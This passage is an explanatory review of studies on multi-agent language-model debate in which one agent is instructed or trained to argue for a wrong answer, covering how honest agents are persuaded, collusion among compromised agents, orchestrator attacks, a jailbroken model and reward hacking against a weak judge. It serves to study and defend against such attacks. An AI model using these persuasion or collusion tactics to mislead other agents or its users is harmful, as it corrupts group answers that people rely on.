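# Whether extra debate rounds let groups of language models recover from a misleading participant

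## What is a debate between language models, and what were extra rounds meant to do?

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. In multi-agent debate, several language models, called agents, work on the same question. They first answer separately, then each reads what the others wrote and answers again. This second step can be repeated. A round is one pass in which every agent gives an answer. The standard procedure, which most later work copies, comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper that had circulated since May 2023.

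The procedure assumes that every agent is trying to answer correctly. But someone may have instructed one of them, or tampered with it, so that it argues for a wrong answer and never gives that answer up. Such an agent is a misleading participant, or adversary. An honest agent is one that tries to answer correctly, whether or not it succeeds. More rounds might give the honest agents time to recognize that the adversary is wrong, or might only give the adversary more time to persuade them. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, ran such debates for up to nine rounds and saw no recovery, although there had been decent reasons to expect one.

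### The procedure

Take three agents and a school arithmetic problem.

1. Each agent receives the problem alone and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. The program that runs the debate copies the other two agents' answers into a new message to each agent and asks for an updated answer.
3. Each agent writes its new answer. All three work from the previous round's texts, so nobody has the advantage of speaking last.
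4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a number of rounds fixed beforehand.
5. The program takes a majority vote over the last round's answers.

The code that Du and colleagues released picks the most common answer, even if it falls short of a majority. In a tie, it picks whichever tied answer comes first in the list, so if three agents give three different answers, it picks the first agent's.

An agent in this set-up has no record of the debate beyond its context, the text the program gives it. In the released code, the context grows each round. Before its second answer, an agent receives the problem and every agent's first answer, including its own. Before its third, it also receives every agent's second answer. Other researchers pass on less. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) defines each revision as a function of the question, the agent's own last response and the others'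 last responses, and *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three inputs. When an agent changes its answer, the growing context keeps the old one, while the shorter context loses it a round later unless some agent's latest response still mentions it. Under both designs, an agent always has its own most recent answer in its context when it revises, whether that answer is right or wrong.

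In the round-robin variant, which *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares with the simultaneous form, agents speak in turn, so later agents read earlier verdicts from the same round. *MADBench* (2026), a security test for debate systems, replaces the vote with an orchestrator, a component that reads the final responses and produces the output. But *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, still describes the typical protocol as independent answers, rounds of revision and a closing vote.

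### What "three rounds" means

Papers differ on whether the independent first answer counts as a round. Amayuelas and colleagues count it and note that a two-round debate therefore has only one round of interaction, so their own three-round debates have two exchanges. Batra and colleagues call it round 0 and then run three more rounds, which makes three exchanges.

| Study | Is the first answer one of the rounds? | Rounds in the main runs | Exchanges |
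|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | yes | 2 | 1 |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | yes | 3 | 2 |
| Wynn and colleagues | no | 2 | 2 |
| Batra and colleagues | no | 3 | 3 |

Du and colleagues report two rounds for most of their runs. The entry rests on the assumption that they count the first answer as one of these rounds, as their released code does. The scripts for school mathematics and biographies set two rounds, and the script for arithmetic sets three. There is still no standard way to count rounds. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026), from the same month as the study by Batra and colleagues, includes the first answer in its count. Du's 2023 paper labels the first answers "Round 1", while the slides of his 2026 talk, *Towards Compositional AI Systems*, label them "Round 0". An advantage of starting from zero is that the round number equals the number of exchanges so far.

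### Debate before a judge

"Debate" also has a second meaning in this field. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. They hoped this would let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. In judged debate, the debaters do not revise towards a common answer, and in several versions each keeps an assigned side even when it is wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) assigns roles but not answers. One copy of a model solves a mathematics problem, another criticises the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. When the judge was weakened further, the solver learned sooner to exploit its errors, but adding a turn in which the solver replied to the critic offset this effect.

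A judge comes to the arguments with no answer of its own to defend or abandon, so success with a judge doesn't show whether extra rounds will lead a debater that has dropped a right answer to take it up again. Likewise, evidence that debaters copy one another's mistakes doesn't show that a separate judge would have been misled by the same arguments.

### The case for more rounds

Du and colleagues gave three arguments for letting agents revise their answers repeatedly. The first was that exchanging answers exposes errors. In one of their examples, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, for a total of 595 gems. One agent found the total at once, while the other guessed 225. After one exchange, the second agent had corrected the number of rubies but still miscounted the emeralds, and answered 560. It reached 595 only after a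 second exchange.

They also reported cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote over the first answers could not have done. For example, when two agents were asked for 10+20×23+3−11×18, they first answered 269 and 369, but after one exchange both gave the correct answer, 275.

Accuracy was also highest with debate. A single copy of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time, solved 67.0% of arithmetic problems. A majority vote over independent answers from three copies raised this to 75.0%, and debate among three copies raised it to 81.8%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, the corresponding scores were 63.9%, 67.0% and 71.1%. The margins of error run to several points, so the gain over voting is less certain than the gain over a single agent. In arithmetic, accuracy kept rising as the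 debate grew longer, although the 2023 version of the paper reports no clear further improvement beyond four rounds.

Du and colleagues' second argument was that the agents converged. The procedure doesn't guarantee agreement, but in practice the agents reached it, and they grew more confident as the debate went on. When the facts were uncertain, however, they settled on one version that was not necessarily correct. Du and colleagues describe the models as rather "agreeable", perhaps as a result of training on human feedback. When a model was sure of a fact, meaning that many copies gave the same answer, they found it very hard to persuade an agent to change its answer. This suggests that an adversary might struggle to mislead honest agents, at least on questions where they are sure.

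The third argument for allowing more rounds came from comparing two versions of the prompt. One asked for a new answer "based off the opinion of other agents", and the other told each agent to use those opinions "as additional advice". The second wording made agents less likely to change their answers, so they took longer to agree, but on school mathematics problems the answer they finally agreed on was more often right.

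All of this evidence comes from agents that were trying to answer correctly, so applying it to a group with an adversary is an extrapolation. No number of rounds will correct an agent that never changes its answer, and the danger is that the other agents will come to agree with it.

### An early test with manipulated models

*Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chern, Fan and Liu, January 2024) was an early study of what happens when some participants in a debate are bad. The researchers took 100 prompts that people had used to try to provoke harmful replies, and paired models told to be harmless with manipulated ones. One manipulated model was a version of Meta's Llama 2 whose further training had removed much of its caution; the researchers also forced its replies to begin with "Sure, here is". A classifier then scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to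 be offensive.

When the manipulated model revised alone, its score fell from 0.621 to 0.527 over two rounds. When it was paired with an ordinary Llama 2 chat model, its score fell from 0.620 to 0.426, so about half of the improvement came with the partner's influence and the rest would probably have happened anyway. The manipulated model also influenced the ordinary one, whose score worsened from 0.279 to 0.358, though a second scoring tool showed almost no change.

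Older OpenAI models did worse. When a neutral copy of text-davinci-003 debated a harmful copy, the neutral copy's score worsened from 0.198 to 0.671, and the harmful copy got worse too. Chern and colleagues also ran five rounds in which one agent's text stayed fixed and only the other agent revised. Most of the change came in the first two rounds, and later rounds had little effect.

Because the models are old, the finding is more relevant to the history of the subject than to its present state. It also addresses a different question from this report's, since the harmful agents in the paired debates revised their replies like the other agents, while an adversary as defined here holds its position. An average offensiveness score also can't show whether any agent left a right answer and later returned to it.

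### Flip, resistance, recovery and lock-in

Suppose three agents must name the capital of Australia. Agents 1 and 2 are honest, and agent 3 has instructions to argue for Sydney. They answer independently in round 0 and then exchange answers three times.

| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (honest) | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| Agent 2 (honest) | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | Canberra |
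| Agent 3 (misleading) | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney |
| Majority vote | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | Canberra |

A flip is a change of answer between one round and the next, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Agent 2 flips twice, in round 1 and again in round 3. Agent 1 shows resistance, which means keeping the right answer under pressure, so it has nothing to recover from. Agent 2's return to Canberra in round 3 is recovery, which means going back to the right answer after leaving it. In round 2, however, agent 2 stayed with Sydney although agent 1 was still arguing for Canberra. The tendency to keep a changed answer is called answer lock-in. If agent 2 had stayed with Sydney in round 3 as well, the group would have finished with the wrong answer. One round is little evidence of lock-in, so a researcher has to measure how often agents keep a changed answer after the next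 exchange, across many questions.

The adversary also votes, so in a group of three, one honest agent adopting its answer is enough to change the result.

Models sometimes change an answer just because they are asked to reconsider it, so other agents don't cause every flip. Batra and colleagues therefore run a reflection control, in which the same models revise their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. They attribute only the difference between this run and the debate run to debate. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) includes a similar condition, in which a model reconsiders after seeing only its own previous answer.

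Recovery is also narrower than self-correction, because an agent must return to a right answer that it was argued out of. The agent that moved from 225 gems to 560 and then to 595 corrected itself, but it had no earlier right answer to recover. Neither did the groups in which everyone began wrong. The 2023 examples therefore show that debate can lead agents to a right answer, but they don't show recovery.

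Final accuracy doesn't show whether a group resisted the adversary or recovered after being misled. Two groups could each answer 100 questions and finish with 90 right. In the first, the honest agents were right on those 90 from the start and never changed their answers. In the second, the adversary turned the vote to a wrong answer on 40 of the 90 in round 1, and the honest agents had reversed all 40 by round 3. Only the second group's result is evidence of recovery. A recovery rate is the number of returns to the right answer divided by the number of departures from it, so it is undefined for the first group, which had no departures. A group of strong models can therefore do very well against an adversary, over any number of rounds, without having recovered from anything.

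## What happened when a debate with a misleading participant ran for up to nine rounds?

The claim that extra rounds give no protection comes from a paper by Amayuelas and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They released it in June 2024 and published it that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Their main experiments were debates with only two exchanges. They then ran nine-round debates to see whether more time would undo the damage done by the misleading participant. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have long since surpassed them.

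### Two honest agents and an adversary

Each debate in the main experiments had three agents, all copies of the same model. Two were honest, and the third, the adversary, received a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with instructions to argue for it and rebut the other agents. The program repeated that answer to the adversary before every new round so that the honest agents could not persuade it to switch.

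The honest agents had no hint that one participant was misleading them. In each round they received the other two agents' texts under the same neutral label, with a request to use them "as additional advice" and answer again. Du and colleagues had found that this wording makes agents less willing to change their answers, so if anything, the prompt made the honest agents harder to mislead.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and three small models that anyone can download: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 14B and Yi 1.5 9B. The questions came from four tests: MMLU; TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions; MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams; and Scalr, which tests legal reasoning with questions that came before the US Supreme Court. Amayuelas and colleagues randomly sampled 100 questions from each test and ran each sample five times. Repetition evens out chance variation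 in a model's replies but adds no new questions, so differences of two or three percentage points deserve little weight.

### What one vote costs

The adversary has a vote, so it does harm even before it persuades anyone. Three honest agents can still reach the right answer if one of them is wrong, but if an adversary replaces one of them, the other two must both be right.

Amayuelas and colleagues work out the cost for agents that are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another. Three honest agents get the vote right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

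*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.8 this comes to 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, or 89.6%. If an adversary takes the place of one of the three, the probability is just *p*², which is 64%. The group has lost 25.6 percentage points and nobody has yet read a word that anybody else wrote. (The calculation ignores ties. The general formula in the paper's appendix also starts its sum one agent too low, though the worked example has the threshold right.)

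Real groups do somewhat better than *p*². Before any exchange, the honest GPT-3.5 agents were right on 55.5% of the TruthfulQA questions on average. Squaring that gives 31%, yet the vote was right on 47.2%. The most likely reason is that copies of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so they are right together more often than independent agents would be. The adversary also gave the right answer on 6.8% of the questions, despite its instructions. The formula therefore explains why one adversary matters so much, but it predicts the actual score poorly.

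### Persuasion over two exchanges

Amayuelas and colleagues used two measures of what the adversary achieved by arguing. One is the change in majority-vote accuracy, which is the share of questions the majority answers correctly in the last round minus the share in the first. The adversary already votes in the first round, so this measure excludes the accuracy lost to its vote alone and captures only what happens once the agents start to read one another.

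The other measure is the change in agreement with the adversary from the first round to the last. Agreement is the share of the other agents that give the same answer as the adversary, averaged over the questions. In a group of three, the share for each question is none, half or all. Accuracy can fall for many reasons, but if agreement with the adversary rises at the same time, the honest agents are probably moving to the adversary's answer.

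The table gives both changes in percentage points, with vote accuracy before the slash and agreement after it.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | Scalr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 / −10.4 | −6.0 / −10.0 | −5.6 / −4.7 | +8.8 / −5.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 / +40.1 | −29.6 / +27.5 | −20.0 / +39.8 | −22.2 / +35.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 / +32.9 | −25.4 / +39.1 | −23.2 / +42.9 | −14.4 / +41.9 |
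| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 / +17.7 | −23.2 / +20.0 | −11.8 / +26.5 | −9.4 / +29.9 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 / +19.4 | −8.6 / +9.8 | −9.0 / +23.4 | −10.6 / +23.3 |

For the four models other than GPT-4o, the vote became less accurate and agreement with the adversary rose on all four tests. With GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, for instance, the vote was right on 47.2% of questions at the start, 34.4% after one exchange and 21.6% after two. The round-by-round tables in the appendix show that each honest agent's accuracy also fell at each exchange for these four models on every test.

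Amayuelas and colleagues did not run a reflection control, so mere reconsideration may account for some of the losses, but it can't be the main explanation. Agents that changed their answers for no particular reason would spread across the wrong options, and it is hard to see how that could raise agreement with a single wrong answer by as much as 43 points.

The paper's summary mentions larger losses, from 10% to almost 40%. This range seems to come from comparing the final vote in a debate with an adversary to the final vote in a debate among honest agents only. If so, it combines the harm from persuasion with the harm from losing an honest vote.

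### How one group lost a right answer

The appendix includes an abridged transcript of three copies of GPT-3.5 debating an MMLU question. The question is why programs in C and C++ are prone to buffer overflow, which happens when a program writes more data into an area of memory than the area can hold. The right answer is (A), that certain predefined functions do not check the length of the text they handle. The adversary had to argue for (B), "No storage check in the external memory".

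Both honest agents initially chose (A) for good reasons, and Agent 1 named two of the functions at fault. The adversary conceded in its opening text that such functions make no checks, but still argued for (B).

After one exchange, agent 1 changed its answer to (B). It gave no new fact about C, but wrote that (B) was "a more encompassing answer" given the broader context of the problem. Agent 2 reviewed the same options and stayed with (A). The vote was now two to one for (B), the wrong answer.

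In the last round, agent 2 received two arguments for (B), one from the adversary and one from agent 1, which had earlier agreed with it. Agent 2 then switched to (B) too, saying it was balancing specific causes against general ones. Agent 1 received agent 2's defence of (A), agent 1's own original answer, but kept (B), so the debate ended in a wrong consensus.

So agent 2 kept its answer when one agent disagreed with it, but changed it when two did. If this is common, each exchange can do more harm than the last, because every agent that switches adds to the number arguing for the adversary's answer. GPT-3.5's average results on MMLU fit this pattern. The honest agents' accuracy fell by about 9 points in the first exchange, from 61.6% to 52.7%, and by another 19 in the second, to 33.5%.

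The transcript also helps explain why a fourth round, or a ninth, might not have helped. Once both honest agents had moved to (B), no agent was arguing for (A). Each honest agent would have started the next round with two new texts supporting (B), and arguments for (A) would have remained only in whatever the program kept of the earlier rounds.

### Up to nine rounds

For the longer test, Amayuelas and colleagues kept the group of three, used TruthfulQA and varied the number of rounds from one to nine. By their count, the longest debates, at nine rounds, had eight exchanges. They hoped the honest agents would use their own knowledge and reasoning to counter the adversary.

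The vote did not recover. Once the honest agents have changed to the wrong answer, Amayuelas and colleagues write, "they do not retract from it", and they conclude that the number of rounds is no defence in this setting. More rounds often made the group less robust. They chose three rounds for the main experiments by the elbow method, which looks for the point where a curve flattens out, so most of the harm presumably came early, and the later rounds did little to repair it. In later adversarial tests, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report in *When collaboration fails* that extra rounds do not reliably help, and the results in *MADBench* were roughly the same with one, two or three rounds.

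TruthfulQA is a hard test of recovery because its wrong answers seem plausible to people and the models were far from sure of the right ones. Even GPT-4o's honest agents began at only 66.6% in the main experiment. Du and colleagues had found it difficult to talk an agent out of a fact that the model was sure of, so a long debate about such facts might have gone differently. The nine-round test can't show whether it would have, because it used only TruthfulQA.

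Another problem with the conclusion is that it combines two claims. The first is that extra rounds do not protect the group, and the second is that an individual model that has switched to the wrong answer does not switch back. The published curve shows the accuracy of the majority vote against the number of rounds. This is good evidence for the claim about the group, at least for these questions and the models of the time, but much weaker evidence for the claim about individual models.

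A flat accuracy curve doesn't show whether the group recovered on any questions. Suppose the vote is right on 30 of 100 questions in both round 5 and round 6. Perhaps no agent changed its answer, or perhaps the group regained eight questions and lost eight others. Even a falling curve shows only that losses outnumbered gains, so the group may still have recovered on some questions.

The accuracy of the vote also doesn't change when the adversary has misled both honest agents on a question and only one of them recovers. Both must return to the correct answer before the vote is right again. In the worst case, one agent could recover on every question where the group had been misled, and the accuracy curve would stay the same.

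The appendices list each agent's accuracy and its agreement with the others in each round of the three-round debates, averaged over all the questions. None of the tables counts how many answers went from right to wrong, or how many of those later changed back to right. Amayuelas and colleagues released software and data with the paper, and if the data include every agent's answer in every round, someone could count these changes without a new experiment. Other researchers have since measured reversals directly.

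Amayuelas and colleagues may well be right that the models "do not retract." They had the debates in front of them, and the buffer-overflow transcript contains a clear case of an agent that had the chance to return to its earlier answer and did not. But the phrase is their description of what they saw. They did not publish a recovery rate, so the description does not establish that the rate was zero.

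### Why GPT-4o looked different

With GPT-4o, the vote improved by 8.8 points on Scalr and 2.6 points on TruthfulQA, and agreement with the adversary fell on all four tests. But in the detailed figures, only one of the four tests supports the idea that GPT-4o used the debate to correct itself despite the adversary.

On Scalr, the honest agents' average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 74.9%. Some of these gains may be recoveries, but with only two exchanges, most are more likely to be first-time corrections of answers that were wrong from the start.

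On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the honest agents' average accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.3% while the vote's accuracy rose. This is possible because the vote's accuracy depends on whether honest agents are right on the same questions. For example, if there are two honest agents and only one of them is right on each of two questions, their average accuracy is 50%, and the adversary's presence makes the vote wrong both times. If the honest agents then agree on the right answer to one question and on a wrong answer to the other, their average accuracy is still 50%, but the group gets one question right. Something like this seems to have happened, since the honest agents' agreement with the rest of the group rose while the adversary's fell.

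The closest result to a recovery in the appendix is on MMLU, where the average accuracy of GPT-4o's honest agents fell from 85.0% to 81.0% after one exchange and then rose to 83.5%. Individual agents' accuracies in that part of the table are all whole percentages, as a single run of 100 questions would produce, so this small rise may amount to three questions for one agent and two for the other. The agents may not have answered those questions correctly earlier. The vote's accuracy kept falling, from 81% to 76% to 75%.

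The fall in agreement can be explained mostly by changes in the adversary's own answers. GPT-4o, the adversary, gave the right answer to 33% of the MMLU questions in the first round, although its instructions named a wrong one. Honest agents that also answered those questions correctly were counted as agreeing with it. By the last round, GPT-4o was right on only 16%, so much of this harmless agreement had disappeared.

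| GPT-4o, change from first round to last | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | Scalr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's own accuracy | −6.8 | −17.0 | −12.9 | −8.8 |
| Agreement with the adversary | −10.4 | −10.0 | −4.7 | −5.9 |

On MMLU, MedMCQA and Scalr, the adversary's accuracy fell by more than the honest agents' agreement with it did, so the change in the adversary's behaviour could explain the whole decline in agreement. The honest agents clearly moved away from the adversary only on TruthfulQA.

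GPT-4o still resisted the adversary well, since its honest agents lost far less accuracy than those of any other model. But each model in these experiments debated a copy of itself, so it is unclear how much of that resistance came from how hard the honest agents were to persuade. Amayuelas and colleagues present the results as a measure of how persuasive each model is, but a large effect could equally mean that the model is easy to persuade. GPT-3.5, for example, may be a strong adversary, a weak defender, or both. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same honest agents against adversaries built from different models.

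### More agents and a warning

If more rounds don't help, more agents might. Amayuelas and colleagues ran three-round debates on TruthfulQA with two to six agents, one of them always an adversary. With two agents, the vote was almost never right, because the honest agent and the adversary tied and ties evidently did not go to the honest agent. Accuracy rose as the group grew.

Voting alone explains much of that rise, because adding honest agents reduces the adversary's share of the vote. If each honest agent is right 80% of the time, as before, a group of five with one adversary has an 81.9% chance that at least three of its four honest agents are right, which is enough for a majority. The equivalent chance in a group of three is 64%. But accuracy in the larger groups still dropped from round to round, and by a similar proportion, from which Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that the adversary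 was persuading agents whatever the size of the group. Strengthening the adversary's arguments usually made the attack more effective.

Amayuelas and colleagues also tried warning the honest agents, when asking them for a new answer, that some of the others might be trying to confuse them and lead them to a wrong one. Across the five models on TruthfulQA, accuracy was generally higher with the warning and agreement with the adversary was generally lower, but some models did not benefit. The researchers judged a simple alert insufficient.

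One reason may be that the warning does not identify the adversary. An honest agent in a group of three reads two texts with identical labels, so the warning might just as well lead it to distrust the other honest agent. If that other agent has already switched to the wrong answer, both texts argue for it. An agent that has also switched would then have to distrust everything it reads, including its own last reply.

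## Do newer models and larger tests give the same result?

Three later studies varied the number of rounds with an adversary in the group, and none found that extra rounds protect the group, which is consistent with the 2024 result. Their results differ much more on how often honest agents give up a right answer. In one test only about 3% did, so that test provides little evidence about recovery. In another, a trained adversary reduced the honest agents' accuracy by almost two thirds.

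### A model that decides instead of a vote

*MADBench*, which a group at Tsinghua University released in September 2026, covers six kinds of attack on debates. In one, the attacker replaces some debaters' instructions so that they argue for wrong answers.

Five agents, all copies of GPT-4o in the main runs, answer 100 factual questions. Each agent can search a collection of documents once before its first answer. It then reads the other four agents' answers, reasons and evidence, and can search once more before it answers again. By default, the debate ends after this one exchange. The orchestrator, another copy of the same model, then decides the group's answer.

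The attack counts as a success when the group wrongly answers a question that it had answered correctly in a run without an attack. The researchers tried three kinds of misleading behaviour. Colluding agents all argue for the same wrong answer, independent agents each choose their own, and inconsistent agents tell different things to different members of the group.

| Compromised agents, out of five | Colluding | Independent | Inconsistent |
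|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.81% | 7.55% | not reported |
| 2 | 16.98% | 11.32% | not reported |
| 3 | 28.30% | 11.32% | 5.66% |

These percentages represent small numbers of questions, and 28.30% matches 15 out of 53. The first row also gives an idea of the noise. A single compromised agent has nobody to collude with, so the two settings should be almost the same, yet the group lost about eight questions in one and four in the other. Some answers also go wrong when no agent is trying to change them. When the three colluding agents pursued other aims, such as running up the cost, between 1.89% and 3.77% of the right answers still became wrong.

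Three colluding agents out of five would win every majority vote. The orchestrator nevertheless kept the right answer on more than 70% of the questions, so the decision rule made a large difference. The orchestrator seems to weigh the evidence in some cases and follow the majority in others. For example, one question was which film has earned the most worldwide, and the reference answer is *Avatar*. In the independent run, all three compromised agents ended on *Titanic* and the two honest agents stayed with *Avatar*. The orchestrator chose *Avatar*, saying that the case for *Titanic* relied on fabricated sources. In the colluding run, the three compromised agents argued for *Avengers: Endgame* from the start, and the orchestrator chose the wrong film and gave the majority as its reason.

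An orchestrator isn't always better than a vote. With one adversary among five agents, a vote goes wrong only if some honest agents are wrong too, but the orchestrator still lost 7.55% to 14.81% of the questions. When the attacker controlled the orchestrator, the group's answer was wrong every time.

### How many honest agents gave way

The attack succeeded on 28.30% of the questions, but the adversaries persuaded a much smaller share of the honest agents. Of the honest agents that began with the right answer, at most 3.26% had switched to a wrong one after the exchange. That figure, which matches 3 agents out of 92, comes from the run with three colluding agents, and the other settings ranged from zero to 2.14%. By this count, most of the group's errors came from the orchestrator's choice between conflicting reports.

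The film question complicates the count, however. In the colluding run, both honest agents first gave the right answer, *Avatar*. After reading three replies in favour of *Endgame*, one changed its answer to "Inconclusive" and the other to "Ambiguous". The first explained that its search had not explicitly confirmed the ranking for 2024. Neither agent adopted *Endgame*, but the orchestrator now had three reports for the wrong film and none that clearly supported the right one.

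*MADBench* defines the switching rate as the share of initially correct agents whose answer becomes wrong, but does not state whether "Inconclusive" counts as wrong. If it does, two of the three switches in the colluding run probably came from this one question, because the example uses the same settings. If it doesn't, more than 3.26% of the honest agents abandoned the right answer, and the published rates don't show how many more.

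Other researchers avoid the problem by adding a third category. In *Disagreements in Reasoning*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) separately count answers that are neither correct nor what the persuader wanted. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, a team leader discusses a task with a misleading advisor and then rejects the wrong solution, accepts it or reaches no decision. The distinction matters in practice because an adversary may not have to convince anyone of the wrong answer. In the film example, making the honest agents doubt their correct answer was enough.

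### What more rounds did

*MADBench* repeated the three-agent collusion attack with one, two and three exchanges. It succeeded on 28.30%, 26.92% and 33.33% of the questions (about 15, 14 and 17 or 18 questions), which shows no trend. The share of runs in which the group took an action the task did not authorise, such as creating a file, showed no trend either (49%, 55% and 47%).

So extra rounds brought no benefit, but this is weak evidence that misled agents stay misled. By the published count, only about three honest agents switched to a wrong answer in the one-exchange run. Even if all of them had returned to the right answer in the next exchange, the group's score would hardly have changed. The switching rates also cover only the runs with one exchange, where an agent that left the right answer had no later round to return to it. However long the debate lasts, the orchestrator still receives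 three reports for the same wrong answer at the end.

Kraidia and colleagues studied a single persuasive adversary and also conclude that adding rounds or agents does not reliably reduce its influence. They report that the adversary lowered the system's accuracy by 10% to 40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Retrieving documents to support the adversary's case could strengthen the attack even when the documents were poor, because they made flawed arguments look more credible.

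The two studies look too similar to count this one as an independent replication of the 2024 experiment. Amayuelas and colleagues reported nearly the same range for the loss of accuracy, and both groups strengthened the adversary by generating several arguments and selecting among them. A replication would need new debates, and similar accuracy losses are not enough to establish that. Until a comparison of the two designs and their data settles whether the debates were new, it is safer to conclude only that both papers describe the same kind of attack and reach the same conclusion about rounds.

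In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran fairly long debates, with three agents and five rounds, but did not vary the number of rounds. The adversary committed to a plausible wrong number and gave brief reasons for it. For the questions that every honest agent had right before the first exchange, the researchers calculated the share on which at least one of those agents was wrong at the end.

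| Honest agents and questions | No adversary | Adversary built from the same model | Same adversary, one honest agent from another model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science problems | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

This measure compares only the first and last answers. An agent that left the right answer in the second round and returned to it by the fifth counts as having kept it. The 30.8% is therefore what remained after any recoveries, so Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, did not fully recover in five rounds. Some of its agents may have recovered on other questions, but the measure can't show this.

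For GPT-4.1 on mathematics, the adversary made little difference overall, with a loss of 9.1% when it was present and 8.7% when it was not. Nilayam and colleagues examined individual debates and found two effects that roughly cancelled out. In some debates, the adversary kept the group from recovering from a wrong answer. In others, it stopped the honest agents from changing a right answer to a wrong one, which they tended to do when they debated only with copies of themselves. Similar effects may also have offset each other in the nine-round curve of 2024.

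The first two columns are not exactly comparable, because the group without an adversary has three honest agents that could slip and the attacked group has only two. The last column is even harder to interpret, because the newcomer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is one of the two honest agents measured and seems to be much better at mathematics than Llama. When it joined two Llama agents with no adversary, the group's last-round accuracy was 71%, compared with 42% for three Llama agents. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come simply from having a stronger model in the group. When gpt-oss-120b was the adversary instead, the honest Llama agents' last-round accuracy was 22%.

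Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, allowed far more rounds, but in a game with no right answer for the group to recover. Each agent starts at a random whole number, and the honest agents try to agree on one number while an insider tries to prevent it. In games of up to ten rounds, the honest agents agreed 45.8% of the time without an insider and 14.0% of the time with one. The attack remained effective when Ju and colleagues raised the limit to 50 rounds.

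### Newer models and models that reason first

Newer models resisted the attack much better in *MADBench*. With three colluding agents, the attack succeeded on 28.30% of the questions when every agent was GPT-4o, on 6.90% with GPT-5 and on 3.28% with GPT-6 Astra, both later OpenAI models. The 3.28% figure matches 2 questions out of 61 and is no higher than the rate at which GPT-4o groups lost right answers when the attackers weren't trying to change them. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra is too large to be chance, but GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by a handful of questions at most.

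It is less clear which part of the group improved, because the orchestrator, honest agents and compromised agents all ran on the same model and the researchers replaced them together. GPT-4o's honest agents hardly ever switched to a wrong answer in the original runs, so they had little room to improve on that measure. Most of the gain probably came from the orchestrator judging evidence better, or from honest agents no longer switching to "Inconclusive". The newer models may also have been less effective adversaries, for example if they did not follow the instruction to mislead as closely.

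The 2024 experiment also left unclear how much of the result was due to the defenders and how much to the attackers. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by testing models against one another in every pairing. They used seven models in ten configurations, since some of the models can either work through a problem at length before answering or reply at once. In each test, one model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, the other argued for a wrong answer, and the first then answered again.

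Weaker models gave in more often, but more capable persuaders were not much more successful than less capable ones. Zhao and colleagues limit this second finding to simple questions. Based on their evidence, GPT-4o's good results in 2024 probably came more from the honest agents' resistance to persuasion than from the adversary's weakness, though Zhao and colleagues did not repeat those debates.

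Reasoning before answering also helped the listener resist persuasion. In models that let users switch reasoning on or off, switching it on reduced the rate of successful persuasion by 7.8% on average when the persuader sent only its argument. When the persuader also sent its own reasoning, which made it considerably more convincing, the reduction was 29.7%. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step had a similar but smaller effect. OpenAI's o4-mini and the reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash kept their right answers most often.

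All of this is evidence of resistance rather than recovery, because the pairs had a single exchange and no model that gave way had the chance to reconsider. Zhao and colleagues also tried chains, in which one model persuades a second and the second then persuades a third. Some chains persuaded the third model more successfully than the first model did directly. That resembles the buffer-overflow debate of 2024, where the second honest agent gave way only after the first had. A group with one weak member may therefore be easier to mislead than tests of its strongest member suggest.

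### Stronger arguments

The adversaries in *MADBench* followed written instructions and had no training in persuasion. Its researchers note that better arguments and evidence might persuade more of the honest agents. In *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (August 2026), Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues explored that possibility by training a model to talk a single listener out of its answer. Ju and colleagues later placed this persuader in a group debate alongside several other adversaries.

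The honest agents were three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small recent model from Alibaba. They debated 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, three times each. Each debate had three rounds, and the agents answered in the first round before exchanging any messages. The adversary had no vote, so it could reduce accuracy only by changing the honest agents' answers.

| Adversary | Honest agents' final accuracy |
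|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| In the manner of Amayuelas and colleagues | 57.8% |
| In the manner of Kraidia and colleagues | 56.4% |
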